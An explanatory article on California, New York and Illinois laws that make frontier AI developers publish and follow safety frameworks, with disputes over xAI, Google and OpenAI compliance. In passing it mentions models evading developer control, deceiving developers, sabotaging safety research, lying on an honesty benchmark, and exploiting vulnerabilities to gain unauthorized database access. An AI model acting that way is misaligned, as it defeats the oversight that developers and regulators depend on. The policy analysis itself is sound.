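# Laws requiring AI developers to publish and follow their own safety frameworks

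## From voluntary safety policies to binding laws

California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a law that requires the largest AI developers to write, publish and follow a plan for keeping their most powerful models from causing a catastrophe. The laws are California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's Senate Bill 315 (SB 315). Each developer writes its own commitments, and the state can seek a fine if the developer breaks them. None of the laws sets a level of safety that a model must reach.

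All three statutes call the document a "frontier AI framework". The enacted text of SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines it as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". The core of a typical framework is a set of conditional promises that the developer will have certain safeguards in place if a model turns out to have a certain dangerous ability. In 2025, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy included such a promise for any model that could significantly help people with only a basic technical education to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic promised stronger defences against users trying to extract that help, and tighter security around the model's weights, the numbers produced by training, which a thief could use to run a copy.

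A threshold is the level of model ability at which a developer's safety promise takes effect. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they define and assess their thresholds and how they apply safeguards once they have the results. They must also address eight other topics, such as cybersecurity and internal governance. The law lets each developer decide where to set its thresholds.

### Promises without a penalty

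Developers first wrote safety frameworks voluntarily. Anthropic published the first version of its policy in September 2023, and OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December. In May 2024, a larger group of companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit. In a July 2025 press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, named Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that had promised safety testing and robust safety protocols.

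The Seoul text carried no penalty, so a company that published a thin framework, or let its framework lapse, risked little more than criticism. In the findings that open SB 53, the California legislature acknowledged that the major developers already treated frameworks as best practice, but added that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient" to protect the public. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the bill that gave the RAISE Act its present form, contains almost the same sentence.

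Both legislatures found the reporting uneven and concluded that it should become mandatory and standardized. Neither found that a developer had broken its promises, or that the promises were too weak. Senator Scott Wiener gave a further reason, to "establish a level playing field." While the commitments are voluntary, a company that spends time and money honouring them competes with companies that don't have to.

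### SB 1047 and the working group

California's legislature had first passed a much stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. The bill, also written by Wiener, would have regulated what developers did as well as what they disclosed. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, developers would have needed safety protocols, cybersecurity protections and a way to fully shut down a model before they began training it. Independent assessors would have audited developers every year, and developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident. The maximum fine would have been 10% of the cost of the computing involved for a first violation and 30% for later ones, so the developer of a model that used $100 million of computing could have been fined up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one.

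Opponents particularly criticized the shutdown duty as technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development, because a developer that has publicly released a model's weights cannot shut down the copies others have downloaded.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. The law firm Goodwin (2025) attributes the veto to concern that the shutdown, testing and audit duties would hold back innovation at the state's leading AI companies. The Future of Privacy Forum quotes a passage from the veto statement in which Newsom wanted regulation "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". These two explanations are compatible, and both left room for a lighter bill based on better evidence.

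To gather that evidence, Newsom convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, led the group. Their final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), was published on 17 June 2025. It endorsed no particular bill, but it warned that the evidence of models contributing to weapons risks and to loss of control had grown even since the group's draft that March. It also offered principles "rooted in an ethos of 'trust but verify.'"

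Trust here means that companies keep managing their own risks, and verification means that outsiders get enough information to check how well they do it. The law firm Farella Braun + Martel, in *California’s New Roadmap for Frontier AI Policy*, summarises the tools the working group had in mind: public disclosure of risks, possibly including the results of internal red-teaming (attempts by a company's own staff to make a model misbehave); a registry of AI incidents like those in aviation and pharmaceuticals; protection for whistleblowers; and external testing of frontier models.

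Three weeks later, on 9 July 2025, Wiener rebuilt SB 53 around these ideas, adding duties to publish safety protocols and report critical incidents. Until then the bill had dealt with whistleblowers and CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster.

Legislators then weakened the bill's verification requirements before passing it. The bill history in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) shows that one version would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2030 to assess whether they had substantially complied with their own protocols. Legislators removed this requirement and replaced a duty to describe testing procedures "in specific detail" with a duty to describe how the developer "approaches" a list of topics. The final law requires disclosure and incident reporting and protects whistleblowers, but it does not require routine outside checks on whether developers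 follow their own frameworks.

### Three laws in ten months

Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it has been in force since 1 January 2026. Lawyers often shorten its title to TFAIA.

New York adopted the same approach as California, but in two steps. IAPP's *The new frontier* (2026) records that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, after legislators had agreed to amend it. The December version was closer to SB 1047. It required an annual independent audit and banned the deployment of any frontier model that would "create an unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The ban would have let the state object to a model's release even if the developer had followed its own protocol. The amendment that Hochul signed on 27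 March 2026 replaced the audit and the ban with a framework duty copied from California's law. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Descriptions of the RAISE Act from before March 2026 therefore refer to a version with different duties and much higher fines.

Illinois became the third state with such a law when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Capitol News Illinois reported that at the signing he complained that Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation" but had been unwilling to. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its central duty, that developers have and follow a framework, applies only from 1 January 2028, according to the enacted text, Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety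 Measures Act*. The annual outside audits that set Illinois apart from the other two states begin on the same date.

In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on who may audit AI systems, but neither requires developers to be audited (Mondaq, *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, 2026).

### Which models, which companies, which harms

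Three definitions determine the reach of these laws, and after the New York amendment they are nearly identical in all three states.

A **frontier model** is a foundation model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. A foundation model is trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A system that only reads X-rays would not qualify, however much computing went into it. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. If a developer spends 9 × 10^25 operations on the first run and another 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26, which exceeds the threshold.

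The computing power that goes into a model is only a rough guide to what the model can do. The California legislature acknowledged this in its findings, where it wrote that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may come to pose significant catastrophic risk and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". SB 53 therefore directs the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions every year, with the first recommendations due by 1 January 2027. Any change requires a vote of the legislature. According to Future of Privacy Forum, an earlier draft would have let the Attorney General change the definitions by regulation, but the final version does not.

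A **large frontier developer** is a company that has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model and that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies under common control, so a small laboratory inside a large technology group counts as large. Money from investors is not revenue, so a start-up could raise billions, train a frontier model and still fall below the threshold. Only large frontier developers must have a framework; smaller frontier developers must make a shorter list of disclosures to the state and the public. The original RAISE Act based its threshold on computing spending, at more than $5 million for a single model and $100 million in total, which would have covered the start-up but might have missed other companies.

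**Catastrophic risk** is the narrowest of the three terms. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must arise from a single incident, and in that incident the model must do one of the following:

- give expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
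- carry out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Under SB 53, a risk is catastrophic only if the potential harm meets requirements for both size and cause. The Future of Privacy Forum's summary lists these as alternatives, which makes the law look far broader than it is. The risk that a model acting alone will mount a cyberattack that destroys $1.2 billion of property is a catastrophic risk. A thousand separate attacks that destroy $2 million each would do more damage in total, but they would not qualify because no single incident comes near the damage threshold. If a criminal closely directs the model through the $1.2 billion attack, the case seems to fall outside the cyberattack clause because a human is supervising.

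The statutes also exclude risks from information available in much the same form outside a foundation model, risks from lawful federal government activity, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. Goodwin points out that the definition leaves out bias, misinformation and loss of privacy as well. A developer can therefore comply with all three laws without having a policy on the harms that most AI users are likely to face.

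### Why lawmakers left the writing to developers

The case for this design rests partly on developers' expertise. The companies that build frontier models run the experiments on them and see new abilities before anyone else does. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report published in November, says that SB 53 "trusts" these companies, which hold much of the relevant technical knowledge, to design and carry out suitable risk management. The legislature's findings also mention the aim to "leverage industry expertise". A threshold written into statute would reflect what legislators understood when they voted, whereas a developer can revise its framework when a new model does something that nobody had tested for. But these companies also have products to sell, so they may not set a threshold where they know it should be.

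The other argument is that disclosure prepares the way for later law. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which lawmakers may entrench rules that do not work if they act early, but may leave the public exposed to serious harm if they wait. They say SB 53 eases the dilemma because developers publish their methods and assessments and incidents are reported to a state agency, producing evidence that a future legislature can use to write firmer rules. They argue that the need has become more pressing since the law passed because risks that were hypothetical now have documented cases, including models that found and exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorized access to external databases.

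Some of the report's writers have ties to the policy it explains. Cuéllar, who co-led the working group, belonged to the report's writing group and has since joined Anthropic. Another writer now works at the California agency that receives incident reports. Even so, the report does not present SB 53 as sufficient. It says California still has to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

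The evidence argument works only if someone can check whether the disclosures are true. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues say the law's approach empowers government bodies to verify companies' claims. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation disagrees. In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), it argues that the law offers "no systematic way to verify compliance", so enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. The group was arguing against SB 53 as a national model and had reason to stress its gaps, but the bill's history supports it on this point because legislators removed the audit provision.

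Better verification would show only whether a developer had followed its framework. Even if an auditor with full access confirmed that it had, the framework could still set its thresholds too high or promise safeguards too weak to matter. The California legislature came close to acknowledging this in the last of its findings in SB 53, where it described its intent as more transparency and added that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care". The law makes the framework enforceable but leaves most of its content to the developer, so it is unclear whether enforcement makes the developer safer.

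## What a framework must contain and what the developer decides

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for its frontier models. The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" each of ten topics, but the developer has a great deal of freedom in what it writes about them.

### The ten topics

The table below follows the order of the list in the enacted text, as AGORA reproduces it. The middle column lists what the framework must describe.

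| Topic | What SB 53 fixes | What the developer decides |
|---|---|---|
| Standards | How the developer incorporates national standards, international standards and industry-consensus best practices | Which standards to use, and how much of each |
| Thresholds | How it defines the thresholds it uses to identify models that could pose a catastrophic risk, and how it assesses models against them | Where the thresholds lie, how many tiers there are, and which tests to run |
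| Mitigations | How it applies safeguards in response to the results of those assessments | Which safeguards to use, how well they must work, and whether any result means a pause |
| Review before use | How it reviews the assessments and the adequacy of its safeguards when deciding to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company | Who carries out the review, what counts as adequate, and what counts as extensive |
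| Outside assessment | How it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of its safeguards | Whom to choose, how much access to give them, and perhaps whether to use anyone at all |
| Updates | How it revisits the framework, including any criteria that trigger an update, and how it determines that a modified model needs a new transparency report | What the triggers are, and how large a modification must be |
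| Security of model weights | How it protects unreleased weights from unauthorized modification or transfer, by insiders as well as outsiders | How strong the protection is, and which attackers it should withstand |
| Incident response | How it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, which the statute defines | How to monitor for incidents, and what to do about one |
| Internal governance | How it makes sure that its staff carry out all these processes | Who is responsible, and who can overrule them |
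| Internal use | How it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight | Which tests to run, how often, and what limits to place on use |

Everything in the middle column is subject matter. Nothing there sets a number or prescribes a particular safeguard.

The developer's freedom matters most in setting thresholds. The statute defines the harm that a developer must guard against, such as $1 billion in property damage from a single cyberattack. But tests measure a model's capabilities, so the developer has to judge which result would mean that the model could cause that much harm. Suppose two developers test their models on 50 simulated company networks. One decides that a model is dangerous if it can take control of 5 of them, and the other sets the figure at 45. Both developers have a threshold and can describe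 how they chose it.

Some of the terms that define the topics also need interpretation. SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, except where the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model, so a developer can give a model to outside testers before it holds the review required for deployment. The statute does not define using a model "extensively" inside the company. If a tenth of a developer's engineers use a new model every day, the developer has to decide whether that use is extensive enough to have required a review of the safeguards first. The last topic on the list is not limited to extensive use, so the framework must still cover catastrophic risk from internal use on a smaller scale.

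SB 53 requires a developer to publish a new transparency report when it deploys a "substantially modified" version of a frontier model. The law doesn't define the phrase, but the framework must describe how the developer decides whether a modification is substantial. A developer that counts fewer changes as substantial will publish fewer reports, unless a court disagrees with its reading of the phrase.

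The developer may also redact the public version of its framework where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must keep the full version for five years and, as far as those same concerns permit, describe what kind of information it removed and why. A developer with a precise cyber threshold might redact the details of the test because attackers could learn from them.

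### Describing an approach

The ten topics in SB 53 require a developer to describe how it applies safeguards, but none requires the safeguards to be effective. The duty to comply with the framework makes the description binding but adds no requirements beyond what the developer wrote. If a food safety law worked this way, a restaurant would have to describe how it refrigerates food, but an inspector would have no maximum temperature to check unless the restaurant had included one.

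Legislators dropped "specific detail" from the bill that would have required more of developers. The version before the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection in July 2025 would have required them to state how far outsiders could reproduce their risk assessments, and whom they would notify of critical safety incidents and on what timeline. The enacted list has neither requirement. The committee also proposed that developers disclose whether they could shut down a model under their control, but this was not enacted either.

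Other changes made the list stricter. The July bill's list did not include thresholds until the committee proposed adding them. The bill also let a developer explain "how, if at all" it excluded some models from its protocol because they posed no material catastrophic risk. The enacted law has no such option, so the framework must apply to every frontier model the developer has, even one it considers harmless.

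Even the July version did not require any particular level of safety. The committee wrote in July, and again in September, that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they assess, mitigate and manage catastrophic risks. If "whether" is accurate, a developer could cover the fifth topic by writing that it uses no outside assessors.

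The committee came to expect less of the document between the two hearings. In July it expected developers to maintain "a baseline standard of safety practices", but by September it expected "a baseline standard of transparency for their processes". The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) also reads the framework duty as one of disclosure, under which developers must "proactively disclose AI governance and risk mitigation practices".

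New York's wording is a little more demanding. The amended RAISE Act (New York State Senate, 2026) requires a framework that "describes in detail how the large frontier developer handles" the same ten topics. "In detail" gives the state grounds to object to a one-sentence answer. "Handles" refers more clearly to what the developer does, whereas a company could describe its "approach" to a problem without having done much about it. But New York's list sets no more numbers or safeguards than California's, so a developer can still describe a lax practice in detail.

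New York can also make the phrase more precise through rules. The act creates an office in the Department of Financial Services that may adopt rules to implement the law. The office may also consider additional reporting or publication requirements if they would help safety and transparency. It could probably use these powers to specify what a detailed description of a threshold contains, such as the test and the score that counts as crossing it. The powers are less likely to let the office choose the score, because the additional requirements the act mentions all concern information. SB 53's section on frameworks gives no California agency a comparable power.

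A developer that operates in both California and New York will probably write one framework for both. If so, New York's wording may determine how much detail Californians can read once the RAISE Act takes effect.

### The deployment ban that New York removed

The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 did regulate results, because it banned deploying any frontier model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". The text reproduced in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) defines critical harm as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to result from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model doing something, with no meaningful human intervention, that would be a serious crime if a human did it.

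The ban was the last of several protections against a weak safety plan. The June text called the plan a "safety and security protocol" and required it, by definition, to describe reasonable protections that would "appropriately reduce the risk of critical harm" if successfully implemented. A plan with inadequate protections might therefore not have counted as a protocol. Whatever the protocol contained, the developer also had to put appropriate safeguards against unreasonable risk in place before deploying a model. The ban applied if those safeguards were still not enough.

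Suppose a developer discovers just before release that its new model gives expert-level help with making a pathogen, and its safety framework has no threshold for biological weapons. Under the June text, the Attorney General could have argued that release would create an unreasonable risk and asked a court to block it. Under the amended act, the Attorney General would have to show that the developer had failed to comply with its framework or with one of the disclosure duties. Releasing the model would not breach the framework unless the framework committed the developer to holding it back. The developer might still be liable under other laws, because the amended act leaves existing rights and remedies in place.

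The June text also defined "deploy" more widely, to include a developer's own use of a model except for purposes such as training and evaluation. A company that used a dangerous model in its own operations could therefore have violated the ban without selling access to anyone. The amended act copies California's definition, which covers only making a model available to third parties.

The version that the legislature passed in June would have required an annual review by the developer itself, but no independent audit. Cooley nevertheless lists an annual independent audit among the duties that the amendment replaced.

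A fair objection to the ban was that "unreasonable risk" has no agreed measure for frontier models, so a developer could test extensively, release a model in good faith and then find that a court disagreed with its judgment. A company can check its own framework before a release much more easily than it can predict what a judge will think reasonable. But courts routinely apply standards of reasonableness to dangerous products, and the vague standard gave developers a reason to be careful when unsure. The consultancy MultiState (2026) notes that the amendment preserved several important provisions of the original act. However, the amendment removed the ban, the separate safeguards duty and the quality test for the protocol. New York can still penalize a developer for an incomplete framework, but it lost its clearest grounds for objecting to one that is complete but too weak.

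### Two passages on cyber risk

Two imaginary passages show how much room this leaves. Each comes from the part of a framework that deals with cyberattacks. The first is strict:

> Before we deploy a frontier model or use it extensively inside the company, we test whether it can take control of 50 simulated company networks without human help. If it takes control of 5 or more, we do neither until our safeguards have passed a test by an outside team. The team makes 1,000 attempts to get the model's help with a cyberattack, and the safeguards must block at least 990.

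The second is weak:

> We take cyber risk seriously. We evaluate our frontier models for cyber capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, using thresholds that we judge suitable at the time. If a model shows such capabilities, we consider appropriate measures before deployment and consult outside experts where useful.

Five of the ten topics relate directly to these passages. The developer would cover the others, such as the security of model weights, elsewhere in the framework.

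| Topic | Strict passage | Weak passage |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Control of 5 out of 50 networks | Thresholds exist, but the reader can't tell what they are |
| Mitigations | Safeguards that block at least 990 of 1,000 attempts | The developer considers measures and promises none |
| Review before use | No deployment or extensive internal use until the safeguards pass | The developer considers the matter before deployment, but no finding prevents it |
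| Outside assessment | An outside team tests the safeguards | Outside experts contribute if the developer finds it useful |
| Internal use | The same test and safeguards apply to extensive internal use | Not mentioned |

The weak passage clearly fails to cover internal use, but the developer could fix this by adding "or extensive internal use" after "before deployment" and a similar sentence about oversight. The strict passage is not quite complete either, because it covers extensive internal use but not a model that circumvents oversight.

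The weak passage has a fair chance of satisfying SB 53 on the other four topics. It mentions each one, and the developer can argue that deciding case by case is how it "approaches" them. That argument is harder to make in New York, where the framework must address the topics "in detail", because the passage contains almost no detail.

The difference matters when a model does badly. Suppose a new model takes control of 12 of the 50 networks, and the safeguards block only 970 of the 1,000 attempts. Under the strict passage, the developer can't release the model. If it does so anyway, anyone with access to the two test results can see that it broke its commitment. Under the weak passage, the developer has promised only to consider appropriate measures, so managers could discuss a stronger filter, decide that it would annoy too many customers, and release the model without it.

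A developer could make the weak passage much more detailed without making it stricter. It could list the tests it runs and the members of the committee that reviews them, explain how the committee votes, and then let the committee decide "which measures, if any, are appropriate". The longer passage would probably meet New York's standard of detail as well as California's, but the managers could still release the model that took over 12 networks.

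Conversely, the developer could weaken the strict passage by raising its threshold from 5 networks to all 50. The passage would be just as precise and easy to enforce, but the model that took over 12 would not trigger any safeguards. Requiring detail therefore does little to prevent lax frameworks, though it helps prevent vague ones.

### Whether an empty description is enough

There is a serious argument that the weak passage violates SB 53 as it stands. The law defines a framework as a set of "protocols" that, among other things, mitigate catastrophic risks, and a protocol is a procedure that people can follow. A promise to consider measures gives staff no procedure to follow when a model proves dangerous, so it is hard to see how it could qualify. The developer must also "implement" the framework, which is possible only if it contains something to carry out. Courts generally try to give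 every word of a statute some effect, and "protocols" and "implement" would have very little if a statement of good intentions were enough.

The legislative record gives this reading some support. In its findings, the legislature called for "standardized, and objective reporting", and thresholds that a developer judges "suitable at the time" are neither standardized nor objective. The September committee analysis also lists what a framework "must include", starting with risk assessment, "including the capability thresholds the developer will use". If a court adopted this reading, the weak passage would fail because it doesn't disclose any thresholds.

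The developer would have good answers. The same analysis contains the phrase "whether and how" and the statement that the bill prescribes no particular standards. The legislature replaced "in specific detail" with "approaches", which suggests that it did not want courts to judge whether a framework is detailed enough. Courts are also reluctant to punish a company under a rule that did not make clear what the company had to do, and SB 53 has no test for how much description is enough.

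New York's Attorney General would start from a better position. The amended RAISE Act provides for a civil penalty when a large developer fails to publish "a compliant document", so a developer can violate the act through what its framework says, even if it follows the framework perfectly. That provision and the words "in detail" make a case against the weak passage fairly promising. The case would be much weaker against the longer version with the committee and the named tests, because that version sets out a procedure, even though it doesn't commit the developer to a result.

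No court appears to have decided the question. In March 2026, Jesus Bernal, a federal judge in California, concluded that another of the state's AI disclosure laws, AB 2013, probably does not violate the First Amendment, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026). AB 2013 requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. Bernal reasoned that this information helps people choose between AI models, so the more permissive rules for commercial speech apply to the disclosures.

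That ruling concerned whether the state may compel a disclosure, and it doesn't settle how detailed a safety framework must be. AB 2013 is also easier to apply, because it lists twelve topics, including whether the developer bought or licensed its data and when it collected the data, and a judge can easily see if an answer is missing. In a case about SB 53, a judge would have to decide whether "we consider appropriate measures" counts as describing an approach to a catastrophic risk.

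## The duty to follow the framework and the rules for changing it

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to follow its published framework. But the developer can change the framework, and the law sets few conditions on how it does so.

### How a sentence becomes a duty

Suppose a developer's framework says, "We will not release a model that can take control of a company network without human help until an outside team has tested our safeguards." SB 53 requires the developer to "implement" and "comply with" its framework, so the developer must arrange the test before any such release. The law's penalty clause separately lists a developer's failure to comply with "its own frontier AI framework" as a violation. To penalize a developer that skips the test, the Attorney General has to prove that the model had this ability, that the developer released it, and that no outside team had tested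 the safeguards. The state doesn't have to show that the release was dangerous or hurt anyone.

The law also restricts what developers may say. A large developer must not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about its implementation of its framework or its compliance with it. No frontier developer, large or small, may make such a statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large developer that skips a test its framework requires and then announces that it followed the framework may therefore have committed two violations.

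The enacted text that AGORA reproduces contains a narrow good-faith exception. It protects only statements, and only if the developer made them in good faith and they were "reasonable under the circumstances". An honest but careless statement would therefore not qualify. If a developer misreads its own framework for understandable reasons, releases a model without the required test and announces that it has complied, the exception may protect the announcement but not the release. Good faith could still reduce the fine for the release, because the amount depends on the severity of the violation.

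The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois act contain the same duty, ban and exception. In Illinois, an outside auditor will also have to report each year whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law's framework section and explain any material deviation.

The duty to comply covers only the document that the developer publishes as its framework under the law, and some developers have written a separate document for this purpose. The duty does not cover promises in blog posts or voluntary policies. The ban on misleading statements still applies to such promises if they concern catastrophic risk, but a sincere promise that the company later breaks was not necessarily false when it was made.

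### Precise and vague promises

In August 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI published a framework with an unusually exact rule against deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a benchmark that measures honesty. A week later it released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, that lied 71.9% of the time on MASK. According to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, xAI argued that the threshold did not apply because it had designed the model for coding. The watchdog AI Lab Watch had pointed out the discrepancy, and The Information reported it the week Newsom signed SB 53.

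xAI faced no penalty because the law was not yet in force. If the same release had happened in 2026, the Attorney General could have based most of a case on the two percentages. xAI would have needed an exception for coding models in its framework, and Gallagher mentions none.

Google's framework is less exact. It commits the company to new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026, Google updated the Deep Think mode of its Gemini 3 model. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When Gallagher's organization, the Midas Project, asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations, a spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. Google later said it had also run further safety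 evaluations before the launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which led Gallagher to suspect that Deep Think had been running on a new model.

A score that more than doubles looks like a material increase in the ordinary sense, but a state lawyer would still have to argue that a reasoning test is the right measure and that the further evaluations were not enough to keep the promise. Google could contest both points, whereas xAI had little room to dispute that 71.9 is more than 50.

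A promise to "consider appropriate measures" would be even harder to enforce, because the minutes of one meeting might be enough to show that the developer had kept it. The developer with the most exact rules therefore takes on the most legal risk under a law that punishes broken promises.

### GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public dispute over the duty to comply began about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. In February 2026, OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first model to reach the "High" level for cybersecurity under the company's Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, which tracks whether AI companies keep their safety commitments, then alleged that OpenAI had broken the framework and therefore the law.

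Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the allegation concerned safeguards against misalignment. These are meant to stop a model from causing harm on its own initiative, for example by deceiving its developer or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project said the High rating required such safeguards and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before deployment.

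OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with SB 53. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. OpenAI had already given this explanation in the system card, the safety report it released with the model. According to Gallagher, OpenAI writes in the system card's introduction that it is "activating associated safeguards", but acknowledges on page 29 that the measures may not appear to meet the framework's standard.

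The dispute turns on one row of a table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the version dated 15 April 2025. The row covers High cyber capability and has three relevant columns:

| Column | Entry for High cyber capability |
|---|---|
| Capability threshold | The model removes bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, for example by automating entire operations against reasonably hardened targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities |
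| Associated risk of severe harm | Attackers could automate and multiply existing kinds of attack. "In conjunction with" long-range autonomy, a model able to bypass OpenAI's technical safeguards could also compromise the company's ability to manage all other risks |
| Risk-specific safeguard guidelines | Require strong security controls; safeguards against misuse for external deployment; and safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment. Contribute to better cyberdefence |

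The text favours the Midas Project. The phrase "in conjunction with" appears in the column that describes the risk, while the safeguards column requires protection against misalignment and does not mention autonomy as a condition.

An appendix to the framework supports the same reading. It lists several claims OpenAI can use to show that its safeguards against a misaligned model are sufficient, including that the model lacks autonomous capability. If the requirement exempted models without long-range autonomy, OpenAI would have had no reason to list lack of autonomy as a way to meet it.

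Others had also understood the framework this way. An earlier commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, observed that cyber was the only category that triggered safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* had described High and Critical as "two clear thresholds that map to specific operational commitments". Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote after reading the documents that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me".

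But the text gives OpenAI's reading some support. The heading of the safeguards column calls them "risk-specific", which suggests that each safeguard addresses a risk in the neighbouring column. The safeguards against misalignment best fit the risk that depends on long-range autonomy, and they would be less useful for a model that cannot act alone for long. Elsewhere, the framework lists a "misalignment" safeguards report for any model with High capability in any category. That line also makes no exception for models without autonomy, but OpenAI put it under the heading "Potential response".

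I find the critics' reading of the trigger more convincing. The report on the model could still have satisfied the requirement, because under the framework, a lack of autonomy is a reason to consider the safeguards sufficient.

That defence would depend on the evidence. The framework's example is evaluations that "show the model cannot act autonomously" in the way the threat model describes. OpenAI's spokesperson made a weaker claim to Nolan, that the model "did not demonstrate" long-range autonomy on "proxy evaluations" and that internal experts had confirmed this. The company also acknowledged that it had no definitive test. Under its framework, OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, so a model that fails to show an ability may still have it.

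The Midas Project's evidence was not conclusive either. It pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. But OpenAI defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out, without human direction, a sequence of actions long enough to cause a "High" harm, such as a cyberattack, including successful social engineering where necessary. A model that can program alone for hours might not meet this definition if it can't persuade an employee to reveal a password.

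The table requires safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment, but the public argument was about a release. The Attorney General would therefore also have to show that OpenAI's own staff used the model on a large scale, or rely on the framework's more general rule that High models need sufficient safeguards before deployment.

OpenAI had time to settle the wording. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported in December that the company was already planning as though each new model could reach High and had noticed its models working autonomously for longer. If a court accepted the critics' reading and found the safeguards missing, OpenAI's honest belief in its own reading would not excuse the breach, though it might excuse the company's claim to have complied, especially since OpenAI explained its reasoning in the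 system card.

The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny an investigation. Gallagher, writing after 20 March 2026, mentions no enforcement action and notes that no independent body can resolve such a dispute before a model is released. The Illinois audits will add outside review from 2028, but an annual audit may come months after the disputed release.

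### The promise to halt development

In the April 2025 version of the same framework, OpenAI made a stricter promise to "halt further development" of models that reach the Critical level in cybersecurity until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out this level for Astra, a model it had not yet released.

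OpenAI introduced stricter security controls, including isolated testing environments and monitoring of Astra whenever it acts as an agent. It paused internal activities that did not yet meet these controls, but work that met them could continue.

If the April 2025 rule still applied, whether this kept the promise to halt depends on the words "reach" and "specified". Failing to rule out a capability is different from finding that a model has reached it. The halt also lasts only until OpenAI has specified a Critical standard, and OpenAI could argue that it did so when it set the stricter controls. The framework does not require anyone outside the company to agree that the standard is good enough, so OpenAI decides when the halt ends.

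### How a developer changes its framework

SB 53 requires a large developer to review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". The developer may conclude that no update is necessary, and it doesn't have to publish the review. If it makes a "material modification", it must publish the modified framework and a justification within 30 days. New York and Illinois have the same rules.

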